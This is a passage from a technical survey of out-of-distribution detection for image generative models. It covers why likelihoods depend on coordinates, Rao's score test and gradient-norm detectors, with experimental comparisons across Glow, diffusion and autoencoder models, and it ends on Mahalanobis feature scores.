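In many dimensions, the stretching factor is the absolute determinant of J(x), the matrix of partial derivatives of g. Taking logarithms gives

log p_Z(z) = log p_X(x) − log |det J(x)|.

If g rescales pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, the last term is the same for every image and the ranking does not change. Most other maps stretch some regions more than others. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 0.4 at x = 0.2 and 1.6 at x = 0.8, so a detector that rejects points with density below 1 rejects the first point. If we record z = x³ instead, the density of z is 2/(3x), which is 3.33 for the first point and 0.83 for the second, so the same threshold rejects the second.

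Le Lan and Dinh (2020) build a general argument on this in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should give the same result for an input whichever of two equivalent descriptions it receives. A perfect classifier satisfies this principle because it can undo the map between the descriptions before it assigns a label. Density scores can violate it by an arbitrarily large amount.

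The proof is short. Pick any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. Keep every coordinate except the last, and replace the last one by

z_D = ∫₀^{x_D} p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, u) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, u) du.

The derivative of z_D with respect to x_D is p/s, and the other coordinates are unchanged, so the determinant is also p/s. The density in the new coordinates is p divided by p/s, which is s, the score we picked. We can pick a score that is highest on the outliers. If s is constant, all inputs have the same density, so the typicality score cannot separate them either. Requiring the new coordinates to follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, does not prevent this. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any two points in two or more dimensions, some continuous map swaps their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

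They also construct an example in ordinary pixel space. About one pixel in a thousand is white, one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, and the rest are shades of black spread over a much larger volume of colour space. White and black have the same density as a result. A density threshold therefore flags only the grey pixels, although a person would pick out the white ones. This example is weaker than the proofs because the grey pixels are the rarest.

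### From RGB to HSV

Even a switch between ordinary image formats can change an image's density. Dauncey and colleagues compared RGB, which records the red, green and blue of each pixel, with HSV, which records its hue, saturation and brightness. They computed the change-of-variables term for the first 20 test images of CIFAR-10, after adding a little noise because the formula applies only to continuous values. Switching to HSV raised the bits per dimension by 0.18 to 1.76, depending on the image. The calculation doesn't involve a trained model, so the shift for each image is the same for any fitted density.

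The shift matters because it varies between images. The largest and smallest shifts differ by 1.58 bits per dimension, more than the gap of about 1.1 between the CIFAR-10 and SVHN averages in the experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues. The spread comes from the volume factor, which is 1/(6M(M − m)) for a pixel whose largest and smallest colour values are M and m, with all values and the hue on a scale from 0 to 1. This factor is very large for nearly grey pixels, because a tiny change in one colour can move their hue a long way round the colour wheel. Images in dull colours therefore lose far more density than vivid ones. An image whose pixels all have M = 0.5 and m = 0.48 gains 1.35 bits per dimension, while one with M = 0.5 and m = 0.2 gains only 0.05.

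The example shows that changing the image format can change whether an individual image is judged out-of-distribution. Whether the SVHN reversal would disappear in HSV also depends on the shifts for SVHN images, so the example alone does not establish that it would.

Likelihood ratios, in principle, don't depend on the choice of coordinates. A change of coordinates adds the same term to both log densities, so it cancels in log p(x) − log q(x). Le Lan and Dinh point out that Bishop's threshold is itself a ratio test with a uniform q, so choosing coordinates amounts to choosing what counts as uniform. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also defend the ratio as a principled method rather than an ad hoc fix. But the ratio requires a background model, q. Ren and colleagues trained theirs on images with randomly replaced pixels, and Dauncey and colleagues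 note that drawing the replacements uniformly makes the method depend on coordinates again.

The choice of coordinates cannot be the only reason likelihood fails to detect out-of-distribution data. The proofs need continuous data, because relabelling discrete images one-to-one leaves their probabilities unchanged. PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, yet it did exactly as badly as Glow on SVHN in the experiments of Serrà and colleagues. Le Lan and Dinh correctly reply that the choice of discrete categories can also be arbitrary, but both models received the same standard pixels.

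### Every single-input test has a blind spot

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no score computed from one input works against every OOD distribution, even if the detector knows the ID distribution P perfectly. A score φ(x) reduces an input to one number, and many inputs share each value. An OOD distribution Q can therefore have the same distribution of scores as P while giving different probabilities to the inputs that share a score. A threshold that rejects 5% of ID inputs then also rejects 5% of inputs from Q, and the AUROC is 0.5.

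Their illustration uses a two-dimensional Gaussian with log p(x) as the score. They move each sample onto the diagonal line x₁ = x₂, keeping its distance from the origin. The log-density depends only on that distance, so it does not change. A thousand of the moved points would visibly lie on a line, but a detector that judges one point at a time cannot use that pattern. A score that measured distance from the diagonal would catch this Q but miss some other one. The typicality score also fails on this Q because it depends only on log p(x).

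The theorem applies to feature scores and gradient scores as well as likelihoods. A gradient norm, for example, misses any distribution of images whose gradients are about as large as those of ID data. Researchers can therefore prove that gradients beat features only for a specified kind of OOD data, not in general. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude that researchers should specify the OOD distributions they care about before comparing scores, and Dauncey and colleagues accordingly restrict the task to data that differ in meaning from the training set.

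The result proves that every score has a blind spot, but it does not prove that any natural dataset lies in it. One score can still be much better than another on all the data an application receives.

### Misestimated densities

Models trained on CIFAR-10 can assign house numbers a high density, but researchers disagree about whether house numbers also have a high density under the distribution that produced CIFAR-10. The typicality argument of Nalisnick and colleagues is compatible with the view that they do, and later work adopted that view. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue that they don't. They reason that one would not expect to draw a house number from that distribution even with infinitely many samples, so its true density there should be zero and the high density is an error in the model.

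The error can be very hard to detect with the usual checks. In their example, P is uniform over a million images, so each has probability 10⁻⁶, and the OOD set has 10,000 images that P never produces. Suppose the model moves 1% of the probability from the ID images to the OOD images. Each ID image drops to 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and each OOD image rises to 10⁻⁶, so every OOD image has a higher likelihood than every ID image. Yet the average log-likelihood of held-out ID data falls by only about 0.01, from −13.816 to −13.826. With an OOD set of 100 images, moving 0.01% is enough, and the average falls by about 0.0001. The model would then generate one of these OOD images only about once in ten thousand samples. Simple images plausibly form such a small set, since they occupy little volume.

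If the two distributions did overlap, a perfect density would not be the best one to use. To show this, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath treated a trained Glow as the true distribution and trained a second, worse Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model averaged 3.67 bits per dimension on the first model's images, compared with 3.45 for the first model. Yet with CelebA faces as OOD data, the second model's AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density. They count this as a reason to doubt the overlap, and it is also a reason not to choose a detector by its held-out likelihood.

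Le Lan and Dinh dispute the assumption of zero density, because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes every density positive everywhere. In reply to the coordinate argument, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out that a point with zero density keeps zero density under any invertible map, so no change of coordinates can give it a higher density than the ID data. Both claims are correct given their assumptions, and no experiment can test whether the supports overlap. Slight noise would make the zero-density assumption strictly false, but the true density at a house-number image would still be close to zero, and the trained models assign such images a much higher density.

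Some evidence from training also supports the misestimation explanation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn local correlations between pixels and generic transformations that are not specific to the training images, which would give smooth images of any kind a high density. They also trained flows directly to lower the density of OOD images, which improved detection. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath did the same with PixelCNN++ and found that the ID likelihoods could stay high. The architectures can therefore represent a better density, but maximum-likelihood training does not produce it. One reason is that the training objective heavily penalises giving too little probability to a training image but only slightly penalises spreading some elsewhere.

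A gradient score is computed by differentiating the same log p, so the errors in this misestimated density carry over to it. Training does not directly constrain the gradients for unfamiliar images, so they are not guaranteed to be large.

### The parameter gradient does not depend on the data's coordinates

Gradient scores do have one provable advantage over the plain likelihood. Let θ be the parameters of a generative model, and describe the data by x or by z = g(x). Then

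log p_Z(z; θ) = log p_X(x; θ) − log |det J(x)|,

∇_θ log p_Z(z; θ) = ∇_θ log p_X(x; θ) − ∇_θ log |det J(x)|,

∇_θ log p_Z(z; θ) = ∇_θ log p_X(x; θ).

The last term of the second line is zero because J depends on the image and the map g but not on the model's parameters. Dauncey and colleagues give this proof and a similar one for the gradient of the ELBO. Converting images from RGB to HSV therefore does not change a gradient score.

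This invariance applies to one fixed model written in two coordinate systems. A new Glow trained on HSV images will process different numbers in its layers, learn a different distribution, and have different gradients. Dauncey and colleagues similarly warn that a model's built-in assumptions about which images are similar remain in its parameters, and so in the gradient. The proof also fails for gradients with respect to the input, such as those in *SCOPED*, because J depends on x.

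An invariant score does not necessarily separate ID from OOD data. A detector that gives every image the same score is invariant and has an AUROC of 0.5. Invariance removes one source of arbitrary rankings, but whether the remaining signal is discriminative has to be tested experimentally.

The gradient also depends on the choice of coordinates. Storing a weight in units ten times as large makes its numerical value ten times smaller and the derivative with respect to it ten times larger. The weight then contributes more to a plain gradient norm, although the model is the same.

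### Rao's score test

Statistics has had a remedy for this since the 1940s. C. R. Rao was breeding mice in Cambridge to map their chromosomes, as Bera and Bilias (2024) recount in *Three Score and 15 Years (1948-2023) of Rao’s Score Test*, and he needed to test whether data from different experiments shared the same parameters. His test starts from the gradient

u(x) = ∇_θ log p(x; θ), evaluated at θ = θ₀,

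where θ₀ are the parameters under test. In OOD detection these are the trained parameters, and the hypothesis is that the new input came from the trained model. (Statisticians call u the score, which has nothing to do with a detector's score.)

For inputs drawn from the model, u averages to zero. This follows from differentiating ∫ p(x; θ) dx = 1, which gives ∫ ∇_θ p dx = 0, and ∇_θ p equals p · ∇_θ log p. The spread of u around zero is the Fisher information matrix,

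F = E[u(x) u(x)ᵀ],

with the expectation over inputs drawn from the model. With a single parameter, F is the variance of u, and u²/F measures the squared gradient in units of its own variance.

With many parameters, one can pick a direction δ and compute the same ratio along it, (δᵀu)² / (δᵀFδ). Rao took the direction that makes this ratio as large as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the maximum is the quadratic form

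S(x) = u(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ u(x).

Rescaling a weight changes u and F but not S. Dauncey and colleagues note that S is also unchanged by any smooth invertible reparameterization of the model, so it does not depend on the coordinates used for the data or the model.

For n independent inputs, the test uses n times F and the sum of the inputs' gradients. If n is large and the hypothesis is true, this sum is approximately Gaussian, and S approximately follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the model has parameters. This is the distribution of the sum of squares of that many independent standard Gaussian variables. A statistician can then look up the value that S exceeds only 5% of the time.

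Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, compared Rao's test, which needs only the trained model, with three related classical tests that require refitting the model to the new input. They tried refitting for two of the three, using a few steps of gradient descent, and found the updates too unstable.

### A Gaussian with one parameter

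Take a one-dimensional Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ and let its mean μ be the only parameter. The gradient is u = (x − μ)/σ², the Fisher information is 1/σ², and therefore

S(x) = (x − μ)² / σ².

S is large for inputs far from the mean. In this case it follows the chi-square distribution exactly, even for one input, and a test at the 5% threshold of 3.84 rejects every input more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. But log p(x) is a constant minus S/2, so S ranks the inputs exactly as the likelihood does, and the gradient adds nothing here.

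If the mean is fixed and log σ is the parameter instead, then u = r²/σ² − 1, where r is the distance from the mean, and F = 2. This gives S = (r²/σ² − 1)² / 2.

| Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Log-density relative to its peak | S, mean as parameter | S, log σ as parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | −4.5 | 9 | 32 |

With log σ as the parameter, the least suspicious inputs lie one standard deviation out, and an input exactly at the mean looks slightly odd. The difference becomes dramatic in many dimensions. For a Gaussian in d dimensions with the same σ in each direction,

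S = (r²/σ² − d)² / (2d),

which is 2/d times the square of the typicality score. At d = 3,072, the point at the mean gets S = 1,536, where a typical value is about 1. When the means are the parameters, the same point gets S = 0 and passes as the most ordinary input possible. Bergamin and colleagues use the version with the means to argue for combining Rao's test with typicality.

So the gradient can reproduce the likelihood, typicality, or neither, depending on which parameters the model has. A deep network has millions of parameters, and nobody can tell in advance which inputs will get a large S. This is one reason why results for gradient scores on one architecture may not carry over to another.

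### Why the assumptions are doubtful for deep networks

The chi-square distribution is a large-sample result, but a detector usually scores one input at a time. In the small example, with log σ as the parameter and n = 1, a threshold meant to reject 1% of ID inputs rejects about 3%.

The formula also needs F to be invertible. F is singular if moving the parameters in some direction leaves the model's distribution unchanged, because the gradient along that direction is always zero. Such changes are common in neural networks. With the widely used ReLU activation, for instance, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the output. Bergamin and colleagues acknowledge that deep generative models typically violate the invertibility condition.

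Another assumption is that θ₀ is the right model for ID data. In practice, θ₀ is a maximum-likelihood estimate, and engineers stop training before it fully converges. The misestimation argument also suggests that the fitted density can be badly wrong in places. If θ₀ is wrong, F computed from the model's own samples may differ from F computed from real ID images. The typicality test's entropy estimate had a similar weakness.

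Rao's test is also optimal only against nearby alternatives. For a single parameter, Bera and Bilias derive it as the most powerful test against values slightly to one side of θ₀. They cite the argument that a large sample will reveal a distant alternative anyway, but this doesn't help when the sample is one image. A small change to the weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10 would not make it a good model of house numbers, and possibly no setting of the weights would.

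These failures hurt the threshold more than the ranking. A practitioner can set the threshold on held-out ID images instead of using the chi-square table, and AUROC requires no threshold. S can still rank inputs well when its distribution is unknown, though the theory no longer gives a reason to expect that it will.

The last obstacle is the size of the Fisher matrix F. The Glow model of Dauncey and colleagues has about 44 million parameters, so storing F would take about 7,700 terabytes, and inverting it would be even harder. Gradient scores for generative models therefore replace F with something much smaller, such as the identity matrix, a diagonal, or a single number for each layer.

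## Experiments on gradient scores in generative models

Computing the full Fisher matrix is infeasible, so every gradient detector for generative models uses a substitute that takes less compute. Dauncey and colleagues use one number per layer, the norm of the gradient. Their intuition comes from linear regression, where an outlier has high leverage, meaning that including it in the data moves the fitted line a lot. By analogy, a training step on an unfamiliar image should change a trained model's parameters more than a step on a familiar one. The norm measures how large that change would be.

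### One gradient norm per layer

The crudest approximation to the Fisher information matrix is the identity matrix, which reduces Rao's statistic to the squared norm of the whole gradient. Dauncey and colleagues found that gradient norms differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so a few layers dominate this total. For example, if one layer's squared norm is typically about 1,000,000 and another's is about 1, an unfamiliar image that raises the second to 10 changes the total by less than 0.001%, and a detector that uses only the total misses the change.

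Their method therefore treats each layer separately:

1. Compute the image's log-likelihood and, with one backward pass, its gradient with respect to all parameters.
2. For each layer j, with parameters θⱼ, record the squared norm fⱼ(x) = ‖∇_θⱼ log p(x)‖².
3. On held-out ID images, compute the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of log fⱼ for every layer, and fit a Gaussian with these values.
4. Score a new image by its negative log-density under all the Gaussians together, treating the layers as independent.

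Up to a constant, the score is

S(x) = Σⱼ [ (log fⱼ(x) − μⱼ)² / (2σⱼ²) + log σⱼ ],

and a high value suggests OOD data. The log σⱼ terms are the same for every image, so the ranking depends only on how many standard deviations each log-norm lies from its usual value. In the example, if the second layer's log-norm has a standard deviation of 0.5, a tenfold rise is 4.6 standard deviations and adds 10.6 to the score.

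The squares make the score two-sided, so an image with unusually small gradients also looks suspicious, which doesn't follow from the leverage intuition. The method works like a typicality score applied to each layer's gradient norm instead of to the likelihood. For a batch of images, it sums their gradients before taking the norms.

The Gaussians have some theoretical support. If Rao's assumptions held within a layer, fⱼ would be proportional to a chi-square variable with many degrees of freedom, whose logarithm is approximately Gaussian. Dauncey and colleagues report that the Gaussians fit the histograms well. Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant only shifts log fⱼ, so it does not change the score.

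There is less evidence for using one number per layer. Small blocks of the Fisher matrix, estimated from 1,024 generated images, had diagonal entries about five times as large as the others. But in a block of 50 weights, each row has 49 other entries, which together are nearly ten times the size of the diagonal one. Neighbouring layers also have strongly correlated norms, although the correlation fades quickly with distance. Experiments are needed to determine whether these simplifications matter.

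### Glow and diffusion models on the same twenty pairings

Dauncey and colleagues trained models on each of five datasets: SVHN, CelebA, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet32 (ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels). They tested each model against the other four datasets, giving 20 pairings per architecture. Their baseline was the typicality score, which also works with any model and has nothing to tune. The table summarises the AUROCs.

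| Model | Layers | Images per batch | Pairings won by the gradient score | Average, gradient | Average, typicality | CIFAR-10 against SVHN, gradient | CIFAR-10 against SVHN, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1,353 | 1 | 17 of 20 | 0.852 | 0.726 | 0.875 | 0.860 |
| Glow | 1,353 | 5 | 15 of 20, one tie | 0.969 | 0.845 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion | 276 | 1 | 10 of 20 | 0.726 | 0.704 | 0.557 | 0.901 |
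| Diffusion | 276 | 5 | 11 of 20 | 0.879 | 0.813 | 0.846 | 0.998 |
| Variational autoencoder | 48 | 1 | 15 of 20 | 0.542 | 0.500 | 0.590 | 0.566 |

The gradient score clearly did better on Glow. The largest gain was for the model trained on traffic signs, where AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.347 to 0.986. With batches of five, the gradient score lost four comparisons, each by less than 0.001.

On diffusion models, the gradient score lost most of its advantage on single images. It did best on all four pairings for the model trained on CelebA and on none for the model trained on SVHN. Its average was slightly higher only because of the CelebA model. Over the other 16 pairings, it averaged 0.664, compared with 0.672 for typicality. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the field's standard hard case, the gradient score was only a little better than guessing.

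On the variational autoencoder, both scores were poor. The gradient score won 15 pairings, but its best AUROC was 0.669. (The published figures for batches of five on this model repeat the diffusion figures digit for digit, presumably through a copying error, so only the single-image results are usable.)

The diffusion result may partly reflect how Dauncey and colleagues approximated the likelihood before taking its gradient. Computing the full likelihood bound takes about a minute per image, so they used only the last denoising step, with one random draw of noise. When they averaged over five draws, with batches of five images, the gradient score won 13 pairings instead of 11, and its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.846 to 0.987. They saw little or no gain overall, with the average rising from 0.879 to 0.899. Typicality's average fell from 0.813 to 0.762 in the same experiment.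 Averaging out noise should not make a score worse, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The choice of step also mattered. At step 512 of 1,000, the gradient score reached only 0.63 to 0.77 on the model trained on SVHN, while typicality stayed above 0.95.

The way the method combines layers also affects its results on Glow. Dauncey and colleagues tried replacing the joint density with Fisher's method, which converts each norm to a p-value and sums the logarithms. They call the loss small, and it was small on most pairings, but the average AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.790, and the gradient score beat typicality on 12 pairings instead of 17. For the ImageNet32 model tested on traffic signs, the AUROC dropped from 0.997 to 0.448. Both versions use the same gradients, so some of the 17 wins depend on the density estimate.

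The main comparison has only one baseline, typicality. In a side experiment with models trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, Dauncey and colleagues fed the layer-wise gradient norms to a one-class classifier and compared its results with those Serrà and colleagues had reported for complexity-corrected likelihood. The gradient norms did slightly better on PixelCNN (0.979 against 0.967) but much worse on Glow (0.819 against 0.998). The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their own models, but it shows that outperforming typicality on Glow does not guarantee outperforming the best likelihood correction.

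The comparison includes no feature scores and uses only image data. Dauncey and colleagues name large language models as an obvious next test. *GEE* (2019) applied an autoencoder's gradients to network traffic, but Dauncey and colleagues point out that it compares those gradients with the gradients of labelled anomalies, which an unsupervised detector does not have. Newer diffusion detectors don't provide the missing evidence either, because *SCOPED* differentiates with respect to the image and *DUO* uses the sensitivity of internal features.

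### A finer Fisher matrix for each layer

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, arrived at Rao's statistic by asking how much a model would improve if the test image joined its training data. Let u be the image's gradient, N the number of training images and Δ the change in the parameters. To second order, the improvement is roughly

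uᵀΔ − (N/2) ΔᵀFΔ.

The first term is the gain on the new image, and the second is the loss on the old ones. The best change is Δ = F⁻¹u/N, which gives an improvement of uᵀF⁻¹u/(2N). This is Rao's statistic up to a constant. The idea resembles likelihood regret, which optimises an autoencoder's code for every test image. The shortcut processes about 110 images per second, compared with 2.5 for likelihood regret on the same autoencoder.

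Choi and colleagues keep more of F than a single number per layer. In a fully connected layer, the gradient is the outer product of the layer's input h and the loss derivative δ at its output. They approximate the layer's Fisher matrix by

F ≈ E[hhᵀ] ⊗ E[δδᵀ],

where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a Fisher matrix of 10¹² entries, but the two factors have only a million entries each. The method (EKFAC) takes its directions from these factors and then measures the gradient's variance along each direction on the training data.

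The resulting detector, ROSE, standardises each layer's statistic by its mean and standard deviation on ID data, sets negative values to zero and takes the largest value. Unlike the joint density of Dauncey and colleagues, it detects only unusually large gradients, and a single layer can determine the score.

On variational autoencoders, ROSE reached an AUROC of 0.995 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 0.907 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while the likelihood scored 0.161 and 0.081. Likelihood regret did better than ROSE on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, at 0.953. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and a mixture of many OOD datasets, ROSE scored 0.918 and likelihood regret 0.913.

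ROSE was more robust to brightness changes than an older method, the likelihood ratio with randomly replaced pixels. Choi and colleagues varied the brightness of CelebA images from 0.2 to 1.8 times the original. ROSE's AUROC on the CIFAR-10 autoencoder stayed between 0.774 and 0.976, while the likelihood ratio's ranged from 0.010 to 0.870.

With Glow, ROSE improved to 0.940 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but fell to 0.562, little better than chance, for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. On the mixed OOD data with CIFAR-10, it tied with the PNG-based complexity correction at 0.932.

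It is hard to tell what caused the fall because the score changed along with the model. On Glow, Choi and colleagues used only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, to save time, and scored only one type of layer, the invertible 1 × 1 convolutions. Including all the convolutional layers raised the MNIST figure to 0.733. They did not run the finer approximation of the matrix on Glow, but it may not have helped much. On the Fashion-MNIST autoencoder, it raised the AUROC against MNIST only from 0.971 to 0.995, and Choi and colleagues call the overall difference tiny.

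### Combining the gradient with typicality

Bergamin and colleagues kept only the diagonal of F, estimated from training images, and applied Rao's test to the whole model at once. They expected the gradient and the likelihood to catch different kinds of OOD data. One of their examples takes two samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian and makes every coordinate positive. This leaves the typical length of each sample unchanged, so typicality detects nothing. But the two gradients now tend to point in similar directions, so their sum is larger. In D dimensions, the average of Rao's statistic, before dividing by the sample size, rises from 2D to about 3.3D.

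To combine the tests, they convert each score to a p-value, the share of held-out ID images with a score at least as high. Fisher's method then computes

X² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂).

If the tests are independent, X² follows a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom on ID data. Two p-values of 0.05 give X² = 12.0 and a combined p-value of about 0.017. Bergamin and colleagues found that the two scores were nearly independent on a PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST, and that the combined values followed the predicted distribution.

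The experiments covered two PixelCNN++ models, two Glows and a hierarchical variational autoencoder on each dataset. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, Rao's statistic beat typicality on all five models. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, typicality beat Rao's statistic on four of the five. Combining the two scores beat both of them in six of these ten cases and never did worse than the weaker one, so the combination is useful when nobody knows which score will fail. It helped little with near-OOD data. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, no score on PixelCNN++ or Glow exceeded 0.585.

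Bergamin and colleagues found that Fisher's method was generally better than a density estimate for combining their two scores, while Dauncey and colleagues found the opposite for their layer-wise gradient norms. These results can both be right because the settings differ. Fisher's method suits a pair of independent scores for which only high values suggest that an input is out of distribution. The gradient norms are numerous and correlated, and either high or low values can suggest it.

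Gradient AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN vary a lot across the three groups' experiments. The table gives both results where Bergamin and colleagues tested two versions of a model.

| Gradient score | Stand-in for the Fisher matrix | Variational autoencoder | Glow | PixelCNN++ | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dauncey and colleagues | One number per layer | 0.590 | 0.875 | – | 0.557 |
| Choi and colleagues | Kronecker factors; diagonal on Glow | 0.907 | 0.940 | – | – |
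| Bergamin and colleagues, Rao's statistic | Diagonal | 0.734 | 0.766, 0.794 | 0.641, 0.707 | – |
| Bergamin and colleagues, plain norm | Identity | 0.807 | 0.784, 0.859 | 0.801, 0.792 | – |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the Fisher approximation because they use the same networks, but comparing columns does not, because the three groups used different networks. In those two rows, the plain norm of the whole gradient beat the diagonal version on every model, despite the argument that a few layers dominate the norm. But the plain norm failed badly when Bergamin and colleagues trained on SVHN, and it was worse than chance on some models trained on SVHN or MNIST. It may partly reflect the kind of image, regardless of whether the image is familiar. The diagonal version was more reliable when the datasets were swapped.

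### The direction of the gradient

Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection*, had earlier used the gradient's direction instead of its size. Their detector, GradCon, is an autoencoder that compresses an image and reconstructs it. During training they add a term that rewards each new gradient for pointing the same way as the average of all earlier ones:

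L_grad = −average over decoder layers of cos(average past gradient, current gradient).

An unfamiliar image should then produce a gradient that points elsewhere. The final score is the reconstruction error plus a small multiple of L_grad.

The GradCon experiments trained each model on one CIFAR-10 class and treated the other nine as anomalies. The reconstruction error of an ordinary convolutional autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.564. After training with the gradient term, the reconstruction error gave 0.554 and the gradient term alone gave 0.661. The gains were largest for cars and trucks, where the ordinary reconstruction error was well below chance. The full score, which combines both terms, reached 0.664 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST, compared with 0.657 and 0.975 for the best competing method on each dataset. GradCon used about 231,000 parameters, while the competing networks with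 reported sizes had more than six million.

Deep SVDD, one of these competitors, is close to a feature score because it measures an image's distance from a centre in a network's feature space. It averaged 0.648 on CIFAR-10. Kwon and colleagues therefore offer a rare comparison of gradients and features without class labels, but the margin between the two methods is small and they use different, specially trained networks.

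GradCon also cannot run on an existing model, because it depends on the extra training term. Dauncey and colleagues explain why the gradient's direction might be useless without that term. The gradient of the log-likelihood averages to zero over a model's own samples, so near the end of ordinary training the gradients of familiar images should point in widely varying directions. Kwon and colleagues did not test this, because their comparison leaves out the gradient direction of an autoencoder trained in the ordinary way.

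### Layers, model quality and training data

Dauncey and colleagues suggest that the gradient score had a larger advantage on Glow because Glow has more layers, which provide more norms to combine. Their autoencoder results don't fit this explanation well. The gradient score won more pairings on the autoencoder, which had 48 layers, than on the diffusion model, which had 276, though both scores were weak there. Choi and colleagues got good results from the few convolutional layers of an autoencoder's encoder. On their CIFAR-10 Glow, ROSE did worse on every OOD dataset when it used all 96 convolutional layers instead of only the 24 invertible convolutions. However, ROSE takes a maximum, so extra layers give an ordinary image more chances to look extreme, which is less of a problem for a joint density. A direct test would compute the gradient score on the same Glow using a random fifth of its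 layers, but none of these experiments did this.

They also suggest that detection depends mainly on how well the model has learned its training data. Their autoencoder produced images with plausible colours but no coherent objects, and even typicality reached only 0.566 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.868 on the hierarchical autoencoder of Bergamin and colleagues. Both scores probably do fail when the model is very poor.

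The explanation has less support among better models. When Bergamin and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, PixelCNN++ had the best fit, at 2.94 bits per dimension, compared with 3.62 for Glow and 3.87 for the hierarchical autoencoder, but Rao's statistic did worst on it. The two PixelCNN++ models had identical fits, but their AUROCs against SVHN differed by 0.066. Bergamin and colleagues found that scores can change even between checkpoints of one model. However, bits per dimension is an imperfect measure of quality because the small misestimated regions that matter for detection barely affect it.

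The training dataset is a better predictor of which score wins than either explanation. For models trained on CelebA or GTSRB, the gradient score beat typicality in 23 of the 24 single-image pairings that Dauncey and colleagues ran across Glow, diffusion and the autoencoder. For models trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet32, it won 19 of 36, which is close to chance. CelebA and GTSRB each cover a narrow subject (faces and traffic signs), while CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32 are broad. SVHN is narrow too, but typicality was already above 0.92 on every pairing for the SVHN-trained Glow and diffusion models, which left little room for improvement. The pattern comes from only 15 trained models and nobody predicted it in advance, but it appeared on all three architectures.

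## Feature scores and their dependence on the representation

All the gradient scores in the previous section used a model trained to reproduce images. Feature scores usually use a classifier, and training it with labels tends to make it group images by what they show. The score can only be as good as the features, which depend on the network's architecture, pretraining data and fine-tuning.

### Mahalanobis distance

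Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. Every class has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix. With z for an image's feature vector, μ_c for the average feature vector of class c and N for the number of training images, the shared covariance and the score are

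Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} (zᵢ − μ_c)(zᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ,

M(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

A high score means the image lies close to some class. For example, suppose features have two coordinates, class A has its mean at (0, 0), class B has its mean at (8, 0), and the shared variances are 4 and 0.25 with no correlation. The point (3, 0) has a variance-scaled squared distance of 9/4 = 2.25 from A and 25/4 = 6.25 from B, so its score is −2.25. The point (0, 1.5) is half as far from A in Euclidean distance, but its scaled squared distance is 2.25/0.25 = 9, so its score is −9. It looks more anomalous because training features vary little in that direction.

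The method needs labelled training images and one pass through them. With 1,000 classes and 768 features, it stores about 1.4 million numbers. The labels may not matter much, because *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* reports that a 2020 version with a single mean for all classes performed almost as well.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by linking it to the softmax. If the classes are Gaussians with a shared covariance, the log-density of class c contains the terms −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z and μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z, plus constants. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compute class probabilities, leaving a linear classifier followed by a softmax. But a good softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features. The cancelled term matters a great deal for detection because it grows in magnitude as z moves away from the origin in any direction. Classifier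 training doesn't constrain this term, just as it doesn't constrain the free constant in the energy score.

In the original experiments, much of the Mahalanobis detector's success came from two additions to the plain distance. The first shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, which requires a gradient with respect to the image. The second computes a score at every layer and sums the scores with weights from a logistic regression on validation samples. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the plain distance had an AUROC of 93.92 and an FPR95 of 45.49%. ODIN, an output score that also perturbs the image, did better, with 96.65 and 13.45%. Either addition alone brought the Mahalanobis FPR95 below 9%, and both together brought it to 3.58%, with an AUROC of 99.14. Later work mostly dropped the additions and kept the plain distance on the penultimate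 layer, so a weak "Mahalanobis" baseline today is often a different detector from the one that produced the strong original results.

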